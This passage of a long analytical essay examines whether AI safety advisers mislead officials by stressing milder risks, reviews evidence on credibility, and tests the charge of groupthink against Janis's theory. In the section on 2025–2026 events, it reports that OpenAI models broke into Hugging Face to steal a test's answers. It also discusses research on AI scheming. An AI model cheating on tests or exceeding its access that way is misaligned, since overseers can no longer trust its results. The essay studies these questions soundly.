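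Critics also thought Leahy and Alfour were stretching the word "lying". One reader of their post on the Effective Altruism Forum said "mislead" would have been fairer. He compared advocating a second-best policy to campaigning for a minimum wage of $15 an hour while wanting $20, which is dishonest only if the campaigner misrepresents her preference. Some of these replies disappointed Alfour. In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, he described people telling him that lies of omission couldn't be lies, because otherwise nobody would need to add "of omission".

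The minimum-wage comparison is a good defence of people who choose modest policies, but it doesn't excuse someone who lets officials think a modest policy would be enough. It also leaves out the pressure on other people. Tyre found that established advisers in Washington were nearly always somewhat worried about newcomers who might embarrass them. He suspected that this discouraged people from revealing their private beliefs, for fear of being thought loose cannons. Moderation that began as one person's strategy then becomes a norm, which a newcomer may follow without considering whether it works.

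Tyre did know of one adviser who wanted different groups to argue for different policies. Not everyone who saw the problem blamed the advisers. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, OliviaJ agreed that people who withhold their full beliefs make it harder for others to be honest. But the accusations of lying and cowardice didn't seem right to her, and since moving to Washington she had become more sympathetic to people who worked with government.

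### Evidence about credibility

Most of these claims about audiences rest on anecdotes, but some experimental work exists. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed American adults a social media post by a fictional climate scientist. They randomly assigned each person a version of the post, and the versions ranged from reporting a finding to advocating a particular policy. Calling for more nuclear power plants hurt the scientist's credibility, but urging action on climate change or calling for limits on emissions from coal power plants did not noticeably hurt it.

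This result is evidence against the idea that scientists lose credibility whenever they raise an alarm or take a side. If it also holds for AI, researchers may risk more by asking for an unpopular policy, such as a halt, than by saying that the danger is large. But the audience was the general public, and Americans had been hearing about climate change for decades. A senator's adviser hearing about superintelligence for the first time might react differently.

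Some people prefer to talk about milder risks because they worry that warnings about extinction will distract from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in survey experiments in the United States and Britain. Reading headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more. The experiments give little support to this reason for stating milder risks, but they didn't measure what people thought of anyone who warned about extinction.

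ControlAI now briefs legislators directly about extinction, and dozens of British parliamentarians have publicly backed its campaign. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim that talk of extinction makes policymakers stop listening. But ControlAI did not give a milder briefing to a comparable group of legislators, and backing a campaign carries much less political risk than voting for a law that companies oppose. ControlAI had earlier campaigned against deepfakes. One critic suspected that its staff didn't think deepfakes were so important and mainly wanted to slow AI down, while a defender denied that the campaign was misleading. Whoever was right, the dispute shows that choosing a milder concern can also damage a group's credibility.

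A volunteer at PauseAI, another campaign group, once expected milder concerns to attract supporters who would later come to worry about extinction, much as people who go vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. After about a year, the volunteer had changed their mind. The organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, had shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The volunteer now wanted extinction "front-and-centre" in everything PauseAI did. This is one person's experience of recruiting activists, and the artists may just have preferred groups that cared mainly about art.

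Some people have kept an audience despite giving very high estimates of the risk from AI. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Daniel Kokotajlo in 2023 putting the chance of doom at 70 per cent, and Dan Hendrycks putting it above 80. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement on extinction risk that three lab chiefs signed. Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario that can end with AI killing nearly everyone, which US Vice President JD Vance read. But people whom officials dismissed after one meeting don't appear on lists of experts, so these examples can't show how often bluntness fails.

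An experiment with real briefings would be much better evidence. An organisation could brief 200 legislative staff, choosing at random whether each hears about bioweapons only or about extinction as well. Three months later, a different organisation would ask all of them for a meeting. If about half agreed, the difference in acceptance rates between the two briefings would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, small enough to detect a large loss of credibility. Asking the staff what they thought the briefers feared most would also measure how far the milder version had misled them.

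### The cost to listeners

Suppose 100 experts advise a government, and 40 worry most about bioweapons while the other 60 worry most about an AI takeover. If half of the 60 talk about bioweapons instead, officials hear 70 experts warning mainly about bioweapons and 30 about a takeover. The officials then get wrong which risk worries more of the experts, even though every expert told them about a real danger. They may spend most of their money on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would do little to stop an AI from escaping human control.

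Officials who discover that advisers understate risks may overcorrect. If they learn that advisers tend to state a third of their real estimate, they may triple every number they hear, so that a researcher who gives her real estimate of 30 per cent seems to mean 90.

An adviser who starts with milder risks may also find it hard to raise more severe ones later. Soares worried about people who talk to a member of Congress only about bioweapons, then come back a year later to say that everyone is on track to die. The member could reasonably ask why they hadn't said so before. If they answer that they didn't think the member was ready to hear it, the member has good reason to doubt whatever they say next.

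A researcher can avoid much of this by moderating only her requests. One commenter on Leahy and Gabe's post suggested that organisations state both their ideal policy and the one they are currently pushing for. A researcher could tell an official that she puts the risk at 40 per cent, would prefer an international halt and is asking today for outside audits. The official might still dismiss her as an extremist, but if he supports the audits, he won't think she considers them enough.

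Tyre advised people who might be tempted to lie under direct questioning to prepare an honest answer that wouldn't wreck their careers. He suggested that Matheny say that forecasting is very difficult, but that after following the subject for years he finds the catastrophic concerns credible.

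## Does the AI safety community show groupthink?

People often accuse the AI safety community of groupthink, and some of its members share the worry. In everyday use, the word means little more than too much agreement. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced it in 1971 to explain how capable advisers to American presidents had approved disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He defined it more narrowly, as what happens in a cohesive group when "members' strivings for unanimity override their motivation to realistically appraise alternative courses of action". He modelled the word on George Orwell's "doublethink" and admitted he wanted it to sound unpleasant.

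### Janis's theory

In *Beyond Fiasco*, Aldag and Fuller (1993) describe groupthink theory as a chain in which seven conditions lead to groupthink, groupthink produces eight symptoms, and the symptoms lead to bad decisions.

Janis thought groupthink required a fairly cohesive group, but that cohesion alone wasn't enough. Four other conditions concern how the group works: it has little contact with outsiders, its leader pushes a preferred answer, it has no methodical way of making decisions, and its members have similar backgrounds and ideologies. Two more concern stress: the group faces an outside threat and has little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's, and its members have temporarily low self-esteem because they have recently failed, find the task too hard or see no morally acceptable option.

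A group showing groupthink believes it is invulnerable and its cause is moral. It explains away warnings and stereotypes its opponents. Members put pressure on dissenters, keep their doubts to themselves and wrongly think everyone else agrees. Some become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the rest. The group then considers few alternatives and makes no backup plans.

### How the theory has fared

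Janis based the theory of groupthink on a few famous failures, which he compared with two decisions he thought the government had handled well, the Marshall Plan and the 1962 naval blockade of Cuba. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reports that Clark McCauley later checked these cases against his own list of eight conditions. The failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor met only three, while the Marshall Plan met four and the blockade met five.

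Laboratory experiments have given the least support to cohesion, the condition for groupthink that Janis considered most important. In a 1985 experiment, students in groups that had worked together before held back less information than students in new groups, the opposite of what he would have predicted. A combined analysis of nine laboratory studies found no overall link between cohesion and the quality of decisions, but suggested that cohesion might harm decisions in large groups whose members are held together by personal liking.

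The experiments gave more support to the condition about leaders. Groups whose leaders stated a preference early discussed fewer solutions and tended to accept the one the leader preferred. Aldag and Fuller thought this result was almost true by definition, since a leader who discourages discussion of alternatives will get less of it.

Groupthink theory did badly in its most complete test, an experiment published in 2000 that checked 23 of the theory's predictions. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, reports that the experiment supported two of them and that seven relationships were statistically significant in the opposite direction. Aldag is one of the theory's harshest critics, but even sympathetic reviewers found little support for its full causal chain.

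In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies from the theory's first 25 years. They also found it unclear whether groupthink requires every condition, grows stronger as conditions accumulate, or depends on the particular combination. Janis wrote in 1989 that an investigator should find practically all the symptoms, along with the conditions and the faulty decision-making, before diagnosing groupthink.

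It is much easier to call a decision groupthink after it fails than to test for groupthink beforehand. Suppose dissenters faced pressure in 40 of 50 failed decisions and in 40 of 50 successful ones. Someone who studied only the failures could wrongly blame the pressure for them. Aldag and Fuller also cite evidence that people who know a decision turned out badly infer that the group made it badly.

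Even a careful case study can have this problem. Esser and a colleague found 88 statements relevant to groupthink theory in the official report on the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Twice as many statements suggested groupthink as suggested its absence, and the ratio rose during the last day before launch. Aldag and Fuller replied that the ratio could have risen simply because the group was converging on a decision, as any group does.

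Esser thought it was too early to accept or discard groupthink theory. Janis's list is still a convenient guide to what to look for in AI safety, but counting the items that apply can't establish that a group reasons badly. Evidence about leaders and procedures should count for more than evidence about friendship, because tests have given less support to the role of friendship.

### Agreement, deference and groupthink

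Suppose four people on a safety team have to decide whether a new model is safe to release. If they study the test results separately and all conclude that it is, they merely agree. If three of them trust the fourth's conclusion because she ran the tests, they are deferring to her. It is groupthink if one of them mentions a worrying result and the others pass over it because they are close to a consensus.

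How a group treats a good objection is better evidence of groupthink than how much its members agree. If Paul Christiano changed his p(doom), people who defer to him would change theirs too, whereas a group protecting a consensus might turn on him.

Groupthink can occur even when everyone says what they think. McCauley classed six decisions as groupthink and judged that in four of them, the members had sincerely come to believe in the plan. In the other two, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam, some members had publicly supported the plan while privately doubting it. An anonymous survey that found no hidden dissent in an AI safety organisation would not rule out groupthink there.

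Deference is probably the more common of the two in AI safety. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, four of the 17 experts thought many people in the field didn't think enough for themselves. Ole Jorgensen suspected there were "lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". Jamie Bernardi thought this mattered more now that the field had a major voice in policy, because so much depended on the judgement of a few people.

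### The seven conditions

Janis wrote about small groups making urgent decisions. The AI safety community has thousands of members and does not vote, so some of his conditions for groupthink fit individual organisations better than the whole field.

| Condition | Verdict for AI safety |
|---|---|
| Cohesion | Supported in the older networks, weaker elsewhere |
| Insulation from outsiders | Supported |
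| A leader who pushes one answer | Contradicted for the field, untested inside organisations |
| No methodical procedures | Partly supported |
| Similar backgrounds and ideologies | Supported, from limited data |
| Outside threat, and no hope of a better plan than the leader's | First half supported, second half contradicted for the field |
| Low self-esteem | Untested |

The friendships and hiring practices described earlier are the main evidence for cohesion and similarity. Insulation has the most support of the seven. Eight of the 17 interviewees thought the field was too insular. Two of them wanted more contact with universities, and two thought the field undervalued other disciplines. Gillian Hadfield, one of the critics, said that safety researchers often treat "human values" as a fixed list that everyone shares, a view social scientists would dispute. Two more disliked the field's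 jargon, and the other two thought the field had dismissed people who work on AI ethics.

Transformer reported the same insularity from the point of view of academics. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics had considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues, their main reasons were that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy.

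Alignment researchers have a reasonable excuse for releasing work without peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Many academics in machine learning also post their work online before review. But some researchers who study language complained that newcomers to interpretability kept reinventing existing methods, as one would expect if they had not read outside their own circle.

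The AI safety community seems to be becoming less insular. Saphra said that safety was now a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students, and applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Many of those applicants presumably come from outside the community's Berkeley social circles.

The field has no single leader, and its most famous figures contradict one another. Alex Turner complained in an interview about "hero worship", but people who admire both Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have to choose between them on most important questions. Funders and labs can have a similar influence on researchers, though. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the surge of interest in interpretability "misguided" and attributed it partly to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers.

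The field has methodical procedures for some questions but not others. The labs have responsible scaling policies, and LessWrong has long public arguments in which readers often find mistakes within hours. But nobody there has to answer a critic the way an author must answer a journal's referees, and the field has no agreed way to decide whether an argument for catastrophe has failed. These gaps may matter. In one case study that Esser reviewed, the jury in a drug trial met most of Janis's conditions for groupthink but showed none of the symptoms, and the researchers thought its methodical procedure was the main reason.

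The threat of extinction counts as an outside threat, but people in the field propose many rival plans for dealing with it. As for low self-esteem, several interviewees thought the field had failed in important ways. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, said it "quite possibly has been harmful for the world", and five of the 17 thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind exist, although concern about safety had helped to inspire all three. Those answers could reflect low self-esteem or just honest judgement.

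### The eight symptoms

| Symptom | Verdict for AI safety |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Contradicted for most of the field |
| Belief in the group's own morality | Evidence on both sides |
| Explaining away warnings | Untested |
| Stereotypes of outsiders | Supported by a few reports |
| Pressure on dissenters | Supported in some places |
| Self-censorship | Supported, extent unknown |
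| Illusion of unanimity | Evidence on both sides |
| Mindguards | Weakly supported |

Janis's theory of groupthink is an awkward fit for the AI safety community. Most of the groups he studied were too confident that things would turn out well, but critics of this community call it too gloomy. Members who expect to die in an AI catastrophe do not have the illusion of invulnerability that Janis listed as a symptom of groupthink.

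It is harder to say whether members believe too readily in their own morality. Richard Ngo, one of the interviewees, thought the field was too inclined to seek power. It raises a lot of money, tries to gain influence in companies and governments, and favours people who worry about AI when handing out jobs and grants. He pointed out that an outsider can't easily tell good motives from bad ones when both lead to the same behaviour. Someone sure of her own motives may not see why her behaviour alarms people. But Ngo belongs to the field himself, as does Gleave, who thought it might have done harm, so at least some members don't take its goodness for granted.

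The best argument that safety researchers explain away contrary evidence comes from "Lessons from a Chimp", a paper quoted in Transformer about research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. The paper compares this research to the study of language in apes fifty years ago, when confirmation bias and insularity misled well-meaning scientists. It warns of "groupthink", noting that a small, overlapping set of people had written most of the papers claiming to find scheming, and that these people already expected dangerous AI soon.

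Still, they described a risk of bias without measuring it. Someone could test for it by showing the same transcripts of AI behaviour to safety researchers and to other machine-learning researchers, without revealing which experiment each transcript came from, and asking them to rate how deliberate the behaviour looked. If safety researchers saw more scheming, that would support the warning, though it could also mean they are better at spotting it.

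The evidence for stereotyping is mostly second-hand. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, remembered people in the field complaining about stupid or irrational newcomers. She suspected that rationalists had deliberately kept others out. Two interviewees said colleagues had been too quick to dismiss AI ethicists' concerns on the grounds that extinction was infinitely more important. Gleave thought this was also a practical mistake, because both groups want outside audits and more testing.

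Earlier examples, such as Jessica Taylor's experience at MIRI and Jacob Coxon's account of his colleagues, are evidence of pressure on dissenters and self-censorship in particular places, but they don't show how common either is.

Euan McLean, who carried out the interviews, found more opposition to the standard views than he expected. He worked for FAR.AI and knew the field well, so his surprise is a small sign that insiders overestimate agreement. But members argue so openly about the size of the risk that hardly anyone could think they all agree on it. Esser recommended measuring this symptom by asking each member whether the group is unanimous, and AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers came close to doing that.

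Mindguards protect a group's own members from unwelcome information, whereas most gatekeeping in AI companies controls what the public learns. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for anything unflattering, and whose comments mostly had nothing to do with accuracy. He also said that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. If so, the review has the same effect as a mindguard, because the company's own leaders also miss what those projects would have found.

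By Janis's rule, the community as a whole doesn't have groupthink, because at least one symptom is clearly absent and several are unproven. Under a looser rule that required only three or four symptoms, it would have groupthink, but so would many university departments and political parties.

### How much the field disagrees

The strongest evidence against groupthink is how widely people in the field disagree. A group that valued unanimity above everything else would have pushed its members' estimates of AI risk closer together. Nora Belrose told McLean that she put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1 per cent. She was more worried about extreme inequality becoming permanent, which she put at about 5 per cent. Hendrycks has put the chance of doom above 80 per cent, and Christiano's and Daniel Kokotajlo's figures fall in between. These people were not all estimating exactly the same thing,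 but the odds still differ by a factor of nearly 400, from 1 to 99 at 1 per cent to 4 to 1 at 80 per cent.

The interviewees also disagreed about nearly everything else that McLean asked.

| Question | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Will the first human-level AI be much like today's language models? | 7 yes | 4 no |
| Will progress become extremely fast once AI can do AI research? | 4 likely | 1 unlikely |
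| Is interpretability among the most promising research? | 6 in favour | 2 against |
| Would regulation help prevent a catastrophe? | 7 in favour | 2 unenthusiastic |
| Is it good to campaign for a pause? | 1 yes | 3 no |

None of the rows adds up to 17, because McLean did not raise every topic with everyone. He picked people partly for their diversity of opinion, which makes the field look more divided than it is. But everyone he approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the interviews could not reveal disagreement about whether to take it seriously.

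A wide spread of estimates across the field is compatible with strong conformity inside each part of it. Imagine four organisations with 25 researchers each. Everyone at the first gives an estimate of 5 per cent, everyone at the second 20, everyone at the third 40 and everyone at the fourth 80. A survey of all 100 would show a wide range of views, even though no one disagreed with their own colleagues. Published estimates can't rule this out because they come mostly from well-known people, many of whom lead organisations. To test for it, a survey would have to compare the spread within teams with the spread between them.

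People in the field argue just as openly about strategy. They have publicly accused each other of cowardice over company safety policies, fallen out over SB 1047 and disagreed about whether anyone should work at a lab. One of the three parts of McLean's write-up covers mistakes that safety researchers think their own field has made. Transformer published its criticism of the field even though its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024.

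AI safety researchers can safely call their field insular, because the criticism names no colleague and no false belief, and it makes the speaker look independent. Such criticism is therefore weaker evidence against groupthink than it may seem. Carla Zoe Cremer warned that effective altruists welcomed small disagreements and punished fundamental ones. A better sign of health would be a researcher who argued that her team's central project rested on a mistake and was still working there a year later.

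In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published an exchange between forecasters who were worried about AI and others who were sceptical. Each side considered the other's arguments, but their estimates did not converge.

The worried people and the sceptics stayed apart after talking to each other. This counts against the idea that worried people hold their views only because their friends do, since conversation with well-informed sceptics outside that circle should then have brought the two sides closer. It counts equally against the idea that sceptics are relaxed only because they haven't heard the arguments. But a belief that someone first picked up from friends can become her own and survive a debate with strangers, as in the four decisions where McCauley found sincere belief. People who regard each other as equally honest and well informed should also move towards each other when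 they compare estimates, so each side must have trusted its own judgement more. The reason could be loyalty or a real difference in how they weigh evidence, and either could apply to both sides.

### Whether sceptics show the same symptoms

Some of Janis's symptoms fit sceptics at least as well. An illusion of invulnerability is a better description of people who dismiss warnings of disaster than of people who give them. Krueger wrote that some claims on LessWrong led established researchers to place its users on "mount stupid", the point at which people know very little and feel very sure. Such a claim may deserve ridicule, but a researcher who judges thousands of people by it is stereotyping them. Mark Zuckerberg's complaint about rivals' "doom" somewhat resembles this stereotyping.

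Sceptics can be insulated too. In Severin Field's survey, the least worried AI experts were the least familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence. Many machine learning researchers acknowledged a risk of disaster in surveys but few mentioned it publicly, so the field may have an illusion of unanimity.

However, most sceptics do not form a group in Janis's sense. A robotics professor and a venture capitalist may both think the danger is exaggerated without having met, and neither needs the other's approval. The term "groupthink" fits better at a company whose leader publicly scorns talk of catastrophe and whose staff must decide whether to release a model. Nobody seems to have tested sceptical groups for self-censorship, and most research on conformity about AI risk covers only people who are worried.

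### What the events of 2025 and 2026 prove

Some of the field's shared expectations have held up well. Many safety researchers had long warned that a capable system might reach its goal in ways its developers never intended. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Turner had told McLean in an earlier interview that language models weren't "literal genies", because they usually understood what people wanted. The break-in is consistent with his view, since a model can understand what people want and still cheat, but it makes the older worry look more plausible.

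An incident like this is much weaker evidence for extinction. If a person puts the risk at 10 per cent and thinks such an incident was twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, her estimate should rise to about 18 per cent (from odds of 1:9 to 2:9). She ought to be more worried, but the incident doesn't prove that a colleague who had always said 80 per cent was right.

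Other shared expectations have held up poorly. Bernardi said that the field had once pictured advanced AI as an agent that would reason its way to general intelligence from first principles, whereas current systems get most of their power from huge amounts of training data. Daniel Filan recalled that many people had once expected the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. He said they now expected it to resemble a language model, and he wondered whether they were making the same mistake again. The field changed its mind in response to new systems, which counts against groupthink, but it is less clear whether people did so independently or followed a new fashion.

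Even if the most frightening predictions came true, that would not show that the field had reasoned well. McCauley thought President Kennedy's advisers made two decisions in the Cuban missile crisis. They agreed very quickly on a tough military response, which he classed as groupthink, and then considered the options carefully before choosing the blockade. The crisis ended without a war, but this doesn't show that they had properly examined the first decision. Esser also describes a study of 19 international crises in which decisions with more procedural faults tended to turn out worse, but this is only a tendency, so the outcome of a single decision can't prove how carefully it was made.

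People will accuse safety researchers of groupthink if AI turns out to be harmless, and AI companies if it causes a catastrophe. Those accusations will be weak evidence of groupthink unless somebody has recorded beforehand how each group treated objections.

### Where the charge fits best

The missile crisis also shows that the same people can discuss one question carefully after rushing through another. In AI safety, the charge of groupthink is weak for questions that experiments can answer. Interpretability was the most popular research direction in McLean's interviews, and critics called it a fad, but Google DeepMind later scaled back some of its work in the area, which suggests it could re-examine a fashionable choice. The charge is also weak for p(doom) across the field as a whole, because people disagree about it so much.

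The charge of groupthink fits better when applied to the small circle around MIRI in the 2010s and its views on how and when an AI takeover would happen. That group was close-knit, had a forceful intellectual leader and kept much of its work secret. Nine of McLean's interviewees thought the field had relied too heavily on abstract arguments, including Yudkowsky's. Ajeya Cotra added that secret research gets less criticism from people with other perspectives. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's theoretical work on the grounds that there had been no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. That is a fair defence of its methods, but without experiments the group depended even more on outside criticism to find its mistakes.

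The best candidate for groupthink today is the leadership of a frontier lab considering whether it has to keep building. By Coxon's account, people at Anthropic believed they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. That belief closely matches Janis's condition of an outside threat and no hope of a better plan than the leader's. It also includes a belief in the group's own morality. Some researchers distinguish a fearful kind of groupthink, in which a group avoids facing a likely failure, from an optimistic kind, in which it overestimates its chance of great success. A lab could have both, since it fears its rivals and hopes to create enormous benefits. According to Esser, these researchers argued that making members personally accountable for a decision should prevent the fearful kind but not the optimistic one.

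Even there, the evidence is far from conclusive. Commercial interest explains the wish to keep building at least as well as groupthink does. Groupthink would also tend to keep leaders on their preferred course, but Dario Amodei publicly called for a slower pace in September 2026, and his staff have argued among themselves about what to do with future models.

Labs and non-profits could test themselves for groupthink without waiting for a disaster, using a method from three of the experiments that Esser reviewed. Each member of a team of four gets one fact about an imaginary model that nobody else has. Two of the facts suggest that the model is safe and two suggest that it isn't. The team discusses whether to release it while an observer notes which facts come up. The unwelcome facts would presumably be the alarming ones at a lab that wants to release its models, but they might be the reassuring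 ones at an organisation that expects doom. If 60 teams mentioned 80 per cent of their 120 welcome facts and 60 per cent of their 120 unwelcome ones, the gap of 20 points would have a margin of error of about 11 points.
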